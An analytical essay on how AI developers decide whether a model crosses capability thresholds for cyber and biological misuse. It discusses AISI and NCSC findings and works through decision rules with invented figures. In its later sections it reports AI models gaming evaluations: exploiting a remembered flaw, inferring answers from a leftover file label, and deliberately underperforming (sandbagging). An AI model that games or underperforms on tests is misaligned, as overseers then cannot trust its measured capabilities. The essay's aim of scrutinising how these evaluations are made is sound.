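In December 2026 AISI published results for its hardest simulated network so far, which had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the figures for three OpenAI models, including the one OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity in September.

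| Model | Success | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In this table, the attack went from impossible with Sol to reliable with the first Astra, a change that no percentage can describe. The second Astra achieved the same result at 61% lower cost and in 64% less time. Comparing the second Astra only with the first would miss the earlier change, which matters more.

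However, neither change measures uplift, because AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker, and the results don't show what a skilled team would have needed without AI. The conditions also favoured the models, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

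### The rise in attacks in late 2026

A week before those results, on 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some had shut down services, and others had let intruders into organisations' systems.

The attackers were using tools that companies had developed to test their own security. ARTEX is one of the best-known of these tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that attackers often combined them with open AI models or illegally resold access to closed ones. A security company found such tools running on 8,105 machines, though some of the users were presumably legitimate.

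Very little about the attacks was new. They relied on carelessness, such as weak passwords and badly configured systems, rather than on unknown software flaws or known ones that nobody had fixed. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, had made the same point earlier that month. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, he expects a possibly unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers can now find long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, rather than because AI has produced new kinds of attack.

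Attackers could work faster and more persistently than before. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes, and some of the tools are free.

Persistence alone can raise an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of getting into a company on any given day, and that the days are independent. Somebody who gives up after three days has a 3% chance of success. An AI agent that continues for 100 days has a 63% chance, even if it is no more skilled. Few criminals would spend 100 days of their own time on one small company, but some might pay a few dollars a day for an agent to keep trying.

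Whether this is net new depends on how it is described. "Somebody breaks into a company through a weak password" clearly isn't. "One person probes 10,000 companies for three months on a budget of $5,000" might be, but the NCSC's warning does not contain the figures needed to decide. Criminals have used simple programs to try passwords automatically for decades, so an assessor would also have to compare the new tools with those programs rather than with a person typing passwords by hand.

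The NCSC's statistics could eventually help. Its latest reporting year ended on 31 August, just before the rise began. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* puts that year's totals at 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed the agency's support and 80 were nationally significant. Much higher totals next year would be some evidence of greater volume, though imperfect, because attackers were already using AI before September and publicity may lead more victims to come forward.

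The known harm was also far below the level at which developers' frameworks apply. All malicious cyber activity costs British organisations almost $20bn a year, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Even if AI doubled the number of attacks in Britain, the extra damage would be a serious loss for the country but far below the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's framework.

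### Two factoring records in 16 days

The second case shows how hard it can be to measure what AI has saved, although it involves no attack. The security of RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into the two primes that multiply to make it. Researchers track this difficulty with a public list of challenge numbers.

The record had stood since 2020, when a team factored an 829-bit (250-digit) number. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, put the work at about 2,700 core-years, or 2,700 years of work for one processor core. The team used tens of thousands of machines and finished in a few months.

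The record for factoring RSA numbers was broken twice in September 2026. Cook's *New RSA number factored* reports that Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Both used AI coding agents, which adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and then ran it on idle machines.

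The results were new because nobody had publicly factored challenge numbers that large. By the standard estimate of how the work grows with the size of the number, factoring the 862-bit number takes about 2.6 times as much computing as the 2020 record, and the 896-bit number takes nearly seven times as much. That would be roughly 7,000 and 18,000 core-years on 2020 processors.

The 2020 team had also used open-source software, and others had already moved this sort of work to graphics chips. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a program that uses a different method, had factored challenge numbers of up to 155 digits on such chips. Its developers' timings show how much the running time depends on hardware. One of the smallest challenge numbers took 3 minutes 39 seconds on an older chip and 51 seconds on a newer one, with no help from AI.

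The new records were therefore cheaper for at least three reasons, which are better chips, the use of machines that would otherwise have stood idle, and AI agents that did the programming. Only the last is a saving from AI. To measure it, an assessor would need to know how long a specialist would have taken to adapt the same software by hand. A good specialist could probably have done that work, so "somebody factors an 896-bit number" is a poor candidate for a net new outcome, and "an engineer who is not a specialist factors an 896-bit number within a few weeks" is a better one.

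The idle machines create the same problem as the army laboratory in the anthrax case, where the employer had already paid for everything expensive. Suppose a calculation takes 500,000 hours on a graphics chip that rents for $2 an hour. The owner of an idle data centre might record little more than the cost of electricity, while an outsider would pay $1m. AI can make the programming almost free for both, but the outsider still can't afford the attack.

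Weis thought that many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some older systems still use. By the same standard estimate, breaking such a key takes about 30 times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number. States and large companies can pay for that, but the three people with basic computing training and a budget of $20,000 cannot.

### The same savings for defenders

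Companies can use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems, and every weakness they repair makes an attack more expensive. In late October 2026, for example, AI helped uncover two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites rely on, and governments and companies then worked on urgent updates. The saving went to the defenders if the updates reached most websites before attackers found the same flaws.

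How much the defenders gain depends on timing. Suppose that 1,000 companies have the same flaw and that every d days, half of those still exposed repair it. If attackers need t days to develop an attack, the share of companies still exposed when it is ready is 2^(−t/d). In the invented figures below, AI makes each side ten times faster.

| Who uses AI | Attackers are ready after | Half the remaining companies repair every | Companies still exposed |
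|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 days | 10 days | 250 |
| Attackers only | 2 days | 10 days | 871 |
| Defenders only | 20 days | 1 day | 0 |
| Both | 2 days | 1 day | 250 |

If attackers and defenders speed up equally, the harm doesn't change. Attackers save the same amount in the second and fourth rows, but the harm is more than three times greater in the second, so measuring attack costs alone would not reveal the difference.

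Real companies will not all speed up together. If 800 of the 1,000 adopt AI and the other 200 carry on as before, about 374 are still exposed when the attackers are ready. The 200 slower companies account for almost half of those 374. Many organisations also depend on old equipment that they cannot update, and the NCSC advises them to take it off the internet.

Attackers appear to have been gaining from unrepaired flaws. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon in which 31% of breaches began with such flaws, up from 20% a year earlier. In 2025 the NCSC predicted that AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that by December 2026 the NCSC was telling organisations to deal with flaws within "hours, not days".

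Defenders can often use the strongest models first because developers can restrict who uses a closed model. That advantage ends once somebody releases an equally capable open model. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra during 2027. This delay helps only organisations that use it to make repairs, and the NCSC acknowledges that AI-based defences will take time to mature.

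Some defences directly raise the attacker's costs. The NCSC recommends limiting how many requests a user can make and using decoys to waste an AI agent's time. If decoys absorb nine out of ten attempts, each success costs ten times as much, which cancels a tenfold saving from AI. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest judging defences by the cost they impose on attackers who use AI.

Ordinary software updates can raise those costs too. AISI's hardest network lacked the security updates released since September 2026, so the $168 attack might cost more, or fail, if those updates were installed. The next model might make it cheaper again.

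## Deciding whether a saving crosses the threshold

A trial or cost estimate shows how much a model helps, but developers still have to decide whether that is enough to reach a capability threshold. They use at least four rules. Under strict possibility, the model must let an actor do something they could not do at all before, as in Meta's phrase "uniquely enable". Under the bottleneck rule, it must remove the main obstacle to an attack. Under a third rule, it must raise expected harm beyond a set limit. Under the precautionary rule, a threshold counts as reached unless the developer can rule that out.

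The same evidence can lead to different verdicts under these rules. In an invented example, an attack kills 1,000 people whenever it succeeds. Each decade, one trained group and 20 groups of novices attempt it. A new model slightly improves every group's chance of success.

| | Attempts per decade | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Expected deaths without | Expected deaths with | Increase |
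|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained groups | 1 | 20% | 22% | 200 | 220 | 20 |
| Novices | 20 | 0.5% | 1.25% | 100 | 250 | 150 |
| Total | 21 | – | – | 300 | 470 | 170 |

For novices with the model, for example, expected deaths are 20 × 0.0125 × 1,000 = 250.

The total rises by 57%, and novices account for 150 of the 170 extra deaths. A developer that tested the model only with trained people would report a 10% rise.

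The figure of 470 deaths is an average over many decades, because each successful attack kills 1,000 people. The chance of at least one success in a decade rises from about 28% to 39%. Most decades would still pass without one, so the developer can't check its verdict by waiting to see what happens.

### Strict possibility

An assessor who applies strict possibility finds nothing new here, because the trained group already succeeded one time in five and novices already had a chance, though only 1 in 200. The assessor would reach the same verdict if the model had raised the novices' chance to 50%, which would mean 10,000 expected deaths per decade from novices alone.

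The usual fix is to set a pass mark, the minimum chance of success at which someone counts as able to carry out the attack. If the pass mark is 1%, the novices were unable before and are able now, so the outcome is new. If it is 0.4%, they were able all along, and if it is 2%, they are still unable. Whether the outcome counts as new therefore depends on the pass mark, much as it depends on the choice of budget when an attack becomes cheaper.

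OpenAI's High threshold for biology doesn't specify what share of novices a model must enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the wording could mean 0.01% of novices or 100%.

The strict possibility test works best when the actor had practically no chance of success before getting AI help, for instance because they couldn't complete a necessary step. The assessor can then identify a change in who can attack without estimating how many people will try.

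### Removing the main bottleneck

OpenAI uses the bottleneck rule in cybersecurity. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. To apply this rule to the novices, an assessor must know where they fail. Suppose they have to complete four stages, and the model could have produced the rise to 1.25% in either of two ways.

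| Stage | Chance without the model | Model helps in the laboratory | Model helps elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Obtaining materials | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Laboratory work | 5% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Carrying out the attack | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 0.5% | 1.25% | 1.25% |

Laboratory work is the bottleneck, and the model doesn't remove it in either case. Even when the model helps with laboratory work, seven out of eight groups that reach that stage fail at it. The bottleneck rule therefore leads to the same verdict as strict possibility, even though expected deaths from attacks by novices have risen by 150%.

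The rule is more useful as a warning about the next model, because help with the easy stages does little harm until somebody solves the hard one. If a later model raised success in the laboratory to 80% and changed nothing else in the first column, novices would succeed 8% of the time and cause 1,600 expected deaths per decade. If an earlier model had already improved planning and materials, as in the last column, the same advance would lead to 4,000 expected deaths per decade.

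Some attacks have no single bottleneck. If a group has a 50% chance of completing each of four stages, it completes all four about 6% of the time. A model that raises the chance at each stage to 70% raises the overall chance to about 24% without removing any particular obstacle.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also objects to the word "automating" in the cyber threshold, because AI could greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automates their work. OpenAI could count such help, since the word "including" comes before the examples of automation, but it doesn't have to.

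### A set rise in expected harm

The 57% rise in the example crosses the threshold if the limit is 50%, but not if it is 100%. This is the only one of the four rules that requires an assessor to add up small improvements for different people, and in this example doing so reveals a danger that the first two rules miss.

This method's weakness is the quality of its inputs. Researchers can test success rates, at least on safe substitutes for the real work, but nobody can observe how many novices will attempt an attack in the next ten years. If 5 novices try instead of 20, the same model raises expected harm by 26%. If 80 try, the rise is 103%. An honest assessor would have to report that range, which includes values above and below a 50% limit.

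A percentage can also hide the absolute change, as in the biology trials, so a developer using this rule should set a limit in deaths or money alongside the percentage.

### When the developer cannot be sure

The precautionary rule only works together with one of the others, because the developer has to know what it is trying to rule out. Suppose that is a doubling of expected harm, from 300 deaths to 600. The best estimate, 470, is below 600. But the novices' 1.25% success rate comes from an invented trial in which 5 of 400 groups succeeded, and with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.9%. At 2.9%, total expected deaths would be 800, so the developer cannot rule out a doubling and treats the threshold as reached.

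Under this rule, a small trial leads to stricter safeguards because it leaves more possibilities open. That gives the developer a reason to run a better trial, whereas under the other rules a small trial that finds no clear difference makes release easier. In Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, 77 people used AI. Even if none of them had succeeded, a true success rate of almost 4% would still be possible.

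No trial can rule out every chance of harm, so the developer also has to set a figure for how sure it wants to be. Without one, "we cannot rule it out" could mean anything from a strong suspicion to a remote possibility.

| Rule | Verdict in the example | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict possibility | Not reached | People who had no chance before | Any rise from a small chance to a larger one |
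| Bottleneck removal | Not reached | The advance that makes other help useful | Gains spread over several stages, extra attempts |
| Expected harm up by 50% | Reached | Small gains that add up across many attackers | Little in principle, but it depends on guesses about attempts |
| Precaution, with a limit of 100% | Reached | Dangers that a weak test could hide | The difference between a likely danger and a remote one |

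Expected harm is the best of these for rating a model because it is the only one that measures what people care about. If a developer finds the number of attempts too uncertain, it can use the bottleneck rule as an early warning and use precaution to decide what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Strict possibility is better suited to choosing which dangers to list.

### When a lower price brings more attempts

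The example so far holds the number of attempts constant, but a cheaper attack may bring in groups that could not afford it before. Suppose N = k/Cᵃ, where N is the number of groups able to pay, C is the cost, and k and a are constants. Cutting the cost to a fifth then multiplies N by 5ᵃ, which is five times as many groups if a is 1 and about 2.2 times as many if a is ½.

The formula holds if would-be attackers' budgets follow a Pareto distribution, in which the number of people with more than a given amount of money falls by the same fraction each time that amount doubles. Economists often find this pattern among large fortunes, but whether attackers' budgets follow it is unknown.

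Now suppose the model cuts the cost for novices to a fifth, while the trained group still makes one attempt per decade. Suppose also that the share of people able to pay who make an attempt stays the same.

| Effect of the price cut | Novice attempts per decade | Expected deaths at the old success rates | Expected deaths at the new success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra attempts | 20 | 300 | 470 |
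| Square root | About 45 | 424 | 779 |
| Inversely proportional | 100 | 700 | 1,470 |

In the last row, the price cut alone raises expected deaths to 700, while the better success rates alone raise them to 470. Together they raise the total almost fivefold. A developer that ran a careful trial of success rates but ignored the price would report only the 470.

The right value of *a* probably differs between attacks. If lack of money isn't what stops people, *a* is close to 0 and a lower price changes little. Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars and still failed with biological weapons. For criminals who choose targets by profit, *a* could be much higher, because a price cut makes whole groups of victims worth attacking.

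A price cut can also change the result under strict possibility, since some groups can afford the attack only at the new price. In the bottom row of the table, this is true of 80 of the 100 novice groups. Nothing in the original example counted as new under strict possibility, partly because the scenario did not mention a budget.

### The first precautionary ratings

The best-known determinations about real models have rested on the precautionary rule. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4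 also improved, but Anthropic judged that it was not near the threshold.

After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model in this way even if it had not yet established that the model needed it. It wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary, and it expected to improve them through use. It also noted that judging a model takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. This is a good argument for precaution, because a developer is most likely to run out of time on the most doubtful cases.

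TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Anthropic's Jared Kaplan as saying, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Kaplan described the danger as a novice terrorist making a weapon far more destructive than would otherwise be possible. That danger depends on whether the model lets a novice do something otherwise impossible, and Anthropic chose to act with precaution until it knew the answer.

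Anthropic presented the protections as a precaution that it was not sure it needed. But its policy at the time, as Anthropic summarised it, required them for any model that it had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below a threshold, which, read literally, included Opus 4. Whether the protections were required matters to anyone checking the decision, because a company can withdraw a voluntary precaution more easily than a required one. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

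OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, although the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's earlier models had already been on the verge of High, and the company reasoned that a series of improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model across the threshold.

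Every model OpenAI tested scored above the 80th percentile of PhD experts on unpublished questions about practical laboratory knowledge, but none beat the experts' consensus answers. The new system scored higher than earlier models on a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures, but still scored below the median expert.

Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience most. Less experienced people would still need practical skill and judgement, and the system's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. On this evidence, the people it would help most were better trained than the novices in OpenAI's threshold. The High rating was justified as a precaution, though a strict test of what the system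 made possible would hardly have supported it, because the experts thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice.

Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave Fortune (2025) the same explanation. The company applied several safeguards, including refusals and expert review of suspicious requests. OpenAI then used almost identical wording for GPT-5.

OpenAI had earlier written of treating a model as High. In its later system card for the specialised biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5, it wrote that the model's biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability". This sounds firmer, but OpenAI cautions in its Frontier Governance Framework that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold without being able to establish that a model has reached it. A checker who sees such a change of wording should ask what new evidence about novices supports it.

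### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI next applied the rule publicly to a more serious threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The test results were only days old, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before.

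Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that this was not yet a Critical rating, but OpenAI acted without waiting for one. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky behaviour during training and testing as well as in use. The precautionary rule is most valuable in a case like this, where a capable model can do damage before its developer finishes assessing it.

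OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using another that it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws first made public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than the previous model.

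The strongest evidence came from the tests in which experts supervised Astra without helping it. Its first successful attack on a browser took 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It gained control of an operating system within 12 hours.

Some evidence pointed the other way. Astra solved none of the seven hardest of Irregular's 226 challenges, although it solved 86 overall, compared with 34 for the previous model. OpenAI published this result next to its own results, so readers can see that the rating does not mean the model can break into everything.

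OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after concluding that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. It limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities and warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The Critical rating delayed parts of Astra's development and release but did not prevent them, as the framework allows.

Its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, kept the Critical rating in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on a test built from recent flaws, up from 31.5% for the first Astra, and that even Sol reached 50.5%. Irregular's hardest targets, now numbering 15, remained unbroken. OpenAI tightened its default restrictions and conceded that the new models were less useful than the first Astra for permitted security work. Such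 restrictions also hinder defenders looking for flaws in their own systems, so a precautionary rating does real harm if it turns out to be wrong.

### A threshold that testers disagree about

In biology, where the evidence is harder to interpret, OpenAI published "indicative thresholds" for the first Astra, scores that it would regard as signs of Critical capability. On one test, in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, OpenAI set the threshold at 0.75 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.42, and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45. OpenAI admits that such a figure is difficult to set, but because it published one, outsiders can see what result would have changed the verdict. Most determinations don't include this information.

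The company also retired an older test after reading the models' work. It had not told the models how many of the five options in each question were correct, but some unfinished versions worked out from a label left in the test files that only one was. Astra still scored zero on this test. The previous model had scored 7.6%, and a sudden drop in a stronger model is odd, but a checker could easily find the zero reassuring.

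For GPT-6.2, OpenAI's own tests again showed little progress. Of two outside groups, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz suspected that the model had recognised the tests and deliberately done worse than it could (sandbagging). He doubted, without much confidence, that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology.

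His suspicion is unproven but plausible. OpenAI had found that the first Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to. If a model might be underperforming deliberately, a low score doesn't rule out a dangerous capability. Under a strict precautionary rule, OpenAI would have to show that the tests measured what the model can do, or else treat it as Critical in biology too. The company has begun to prepare for crossing that threshold.

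### Who decides, and on what evidence

Because there was no definitive measure of uplift, Meta left the final assessment to senior decision-makers in its 2025 framework, and a leadership team also decided whether to release each model. For models below the critical threshold, Meta planned to weigh benefits as well as risks. It is reasonable to consider benefits when deciding on a release, but they should not affect the estimate of how much a model helps an attacker. If the same people make both judgments in one process, outsiders cannot tell whether the benefits have influenced the rating.

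Developers should give numbers even without a definitive measure. In the novice example, nobody knows whether there will be 5 attempts or 80, but an assessor can publish the calculation for both. Readers can then see which assumption the verdict depends on.

OpenAI has moved partway towards this. It now estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, according to its Frontier Governance Framework. But the tiers by which OpenAI classifies models contain no probabilities, and the decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Such a judgement may well be better than a mechanical rule, since tests can be flawed, though it is much harder to check.

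Independent assessments have found this problem throughout the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 51%, so companies could close much of the gap without scientific advances.

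Several of the findings bear directly on how developers decide:

- No company stated how much risk it would accept as a probability multiplied by a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm in deaths and dollars, but not what chance of it would be too high.
- Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for putting numbers in their capability thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".
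- Nine scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as more capable attackers.
- Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a position similar to a chief risk officer.
- None promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

Without a stated limit on acceptable risk, nobody outside the company can check a verdict reached by the expected-harm rule. Stelling and colleagues also criticised Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" for defining risk relative to what people could already do rather than by the total harm.

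The researchers scored what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, and the scoring involved judgement. They also accepted that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. Meta and Anthropic have since rewritten their frameworks, so the individual scores are out of date, but the comparison is still useful as a list of what to look for.

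In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what the framework requires, encourages and allows. They concluded that it lets OpenAI's chief executive deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities, and that effective protection needs more than self-regulation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicts that the company will do whatever its leadership wants and that neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board would successfully object.

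That prediction is hard to test, since outsiders rarely learn of objections. In its 2025 and 2026 ratings, OpenAI did choose the stricter verdict when the evidence was uncertain, somewhat to its own disadvantage. But in each case it found safeguards that it considered sufficient, so the ratings don't show what would happen if a strict verdict meant abandoning a model. The critique also notes that OpenAI's first framework promised independent audits of its evaluations, while the second provides for outside assessment only when the company thinks a release warrants it. Nobody outside the company can check its judgement, and the simplest remedy would be an outside assessor with access to the unpublished evidence.

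### Signs of a badly made determination

A checker should be suspicious if a developer does any of the following:

- It gives no limit, or chooses one after seeing the results.
- It uses the fact that an attack was already possible as a reason for a low rating.
- It publishes a percentage without the success rates, attempts and harm behind it.
- It tests only people who could already carry out the attack.
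- It treats a result that is not statistically significant as proof of no effect, without saying how large an effect the trial could have missed.
- It measures success rates and ignores the extra attempts that a lower price could bring.
- It relies on low scores from a model that seems to recognise tests, or on high scores from a test that the model may have seen in training.
- It leaves out testers who disagreed, or mentions them without explaining why it set their findings aside.
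- It announces that it cannot rule out a threshold but protects the model no better than before.
- It does not say who made the decision, or whether anyone without a stake in the release saw the evidence.
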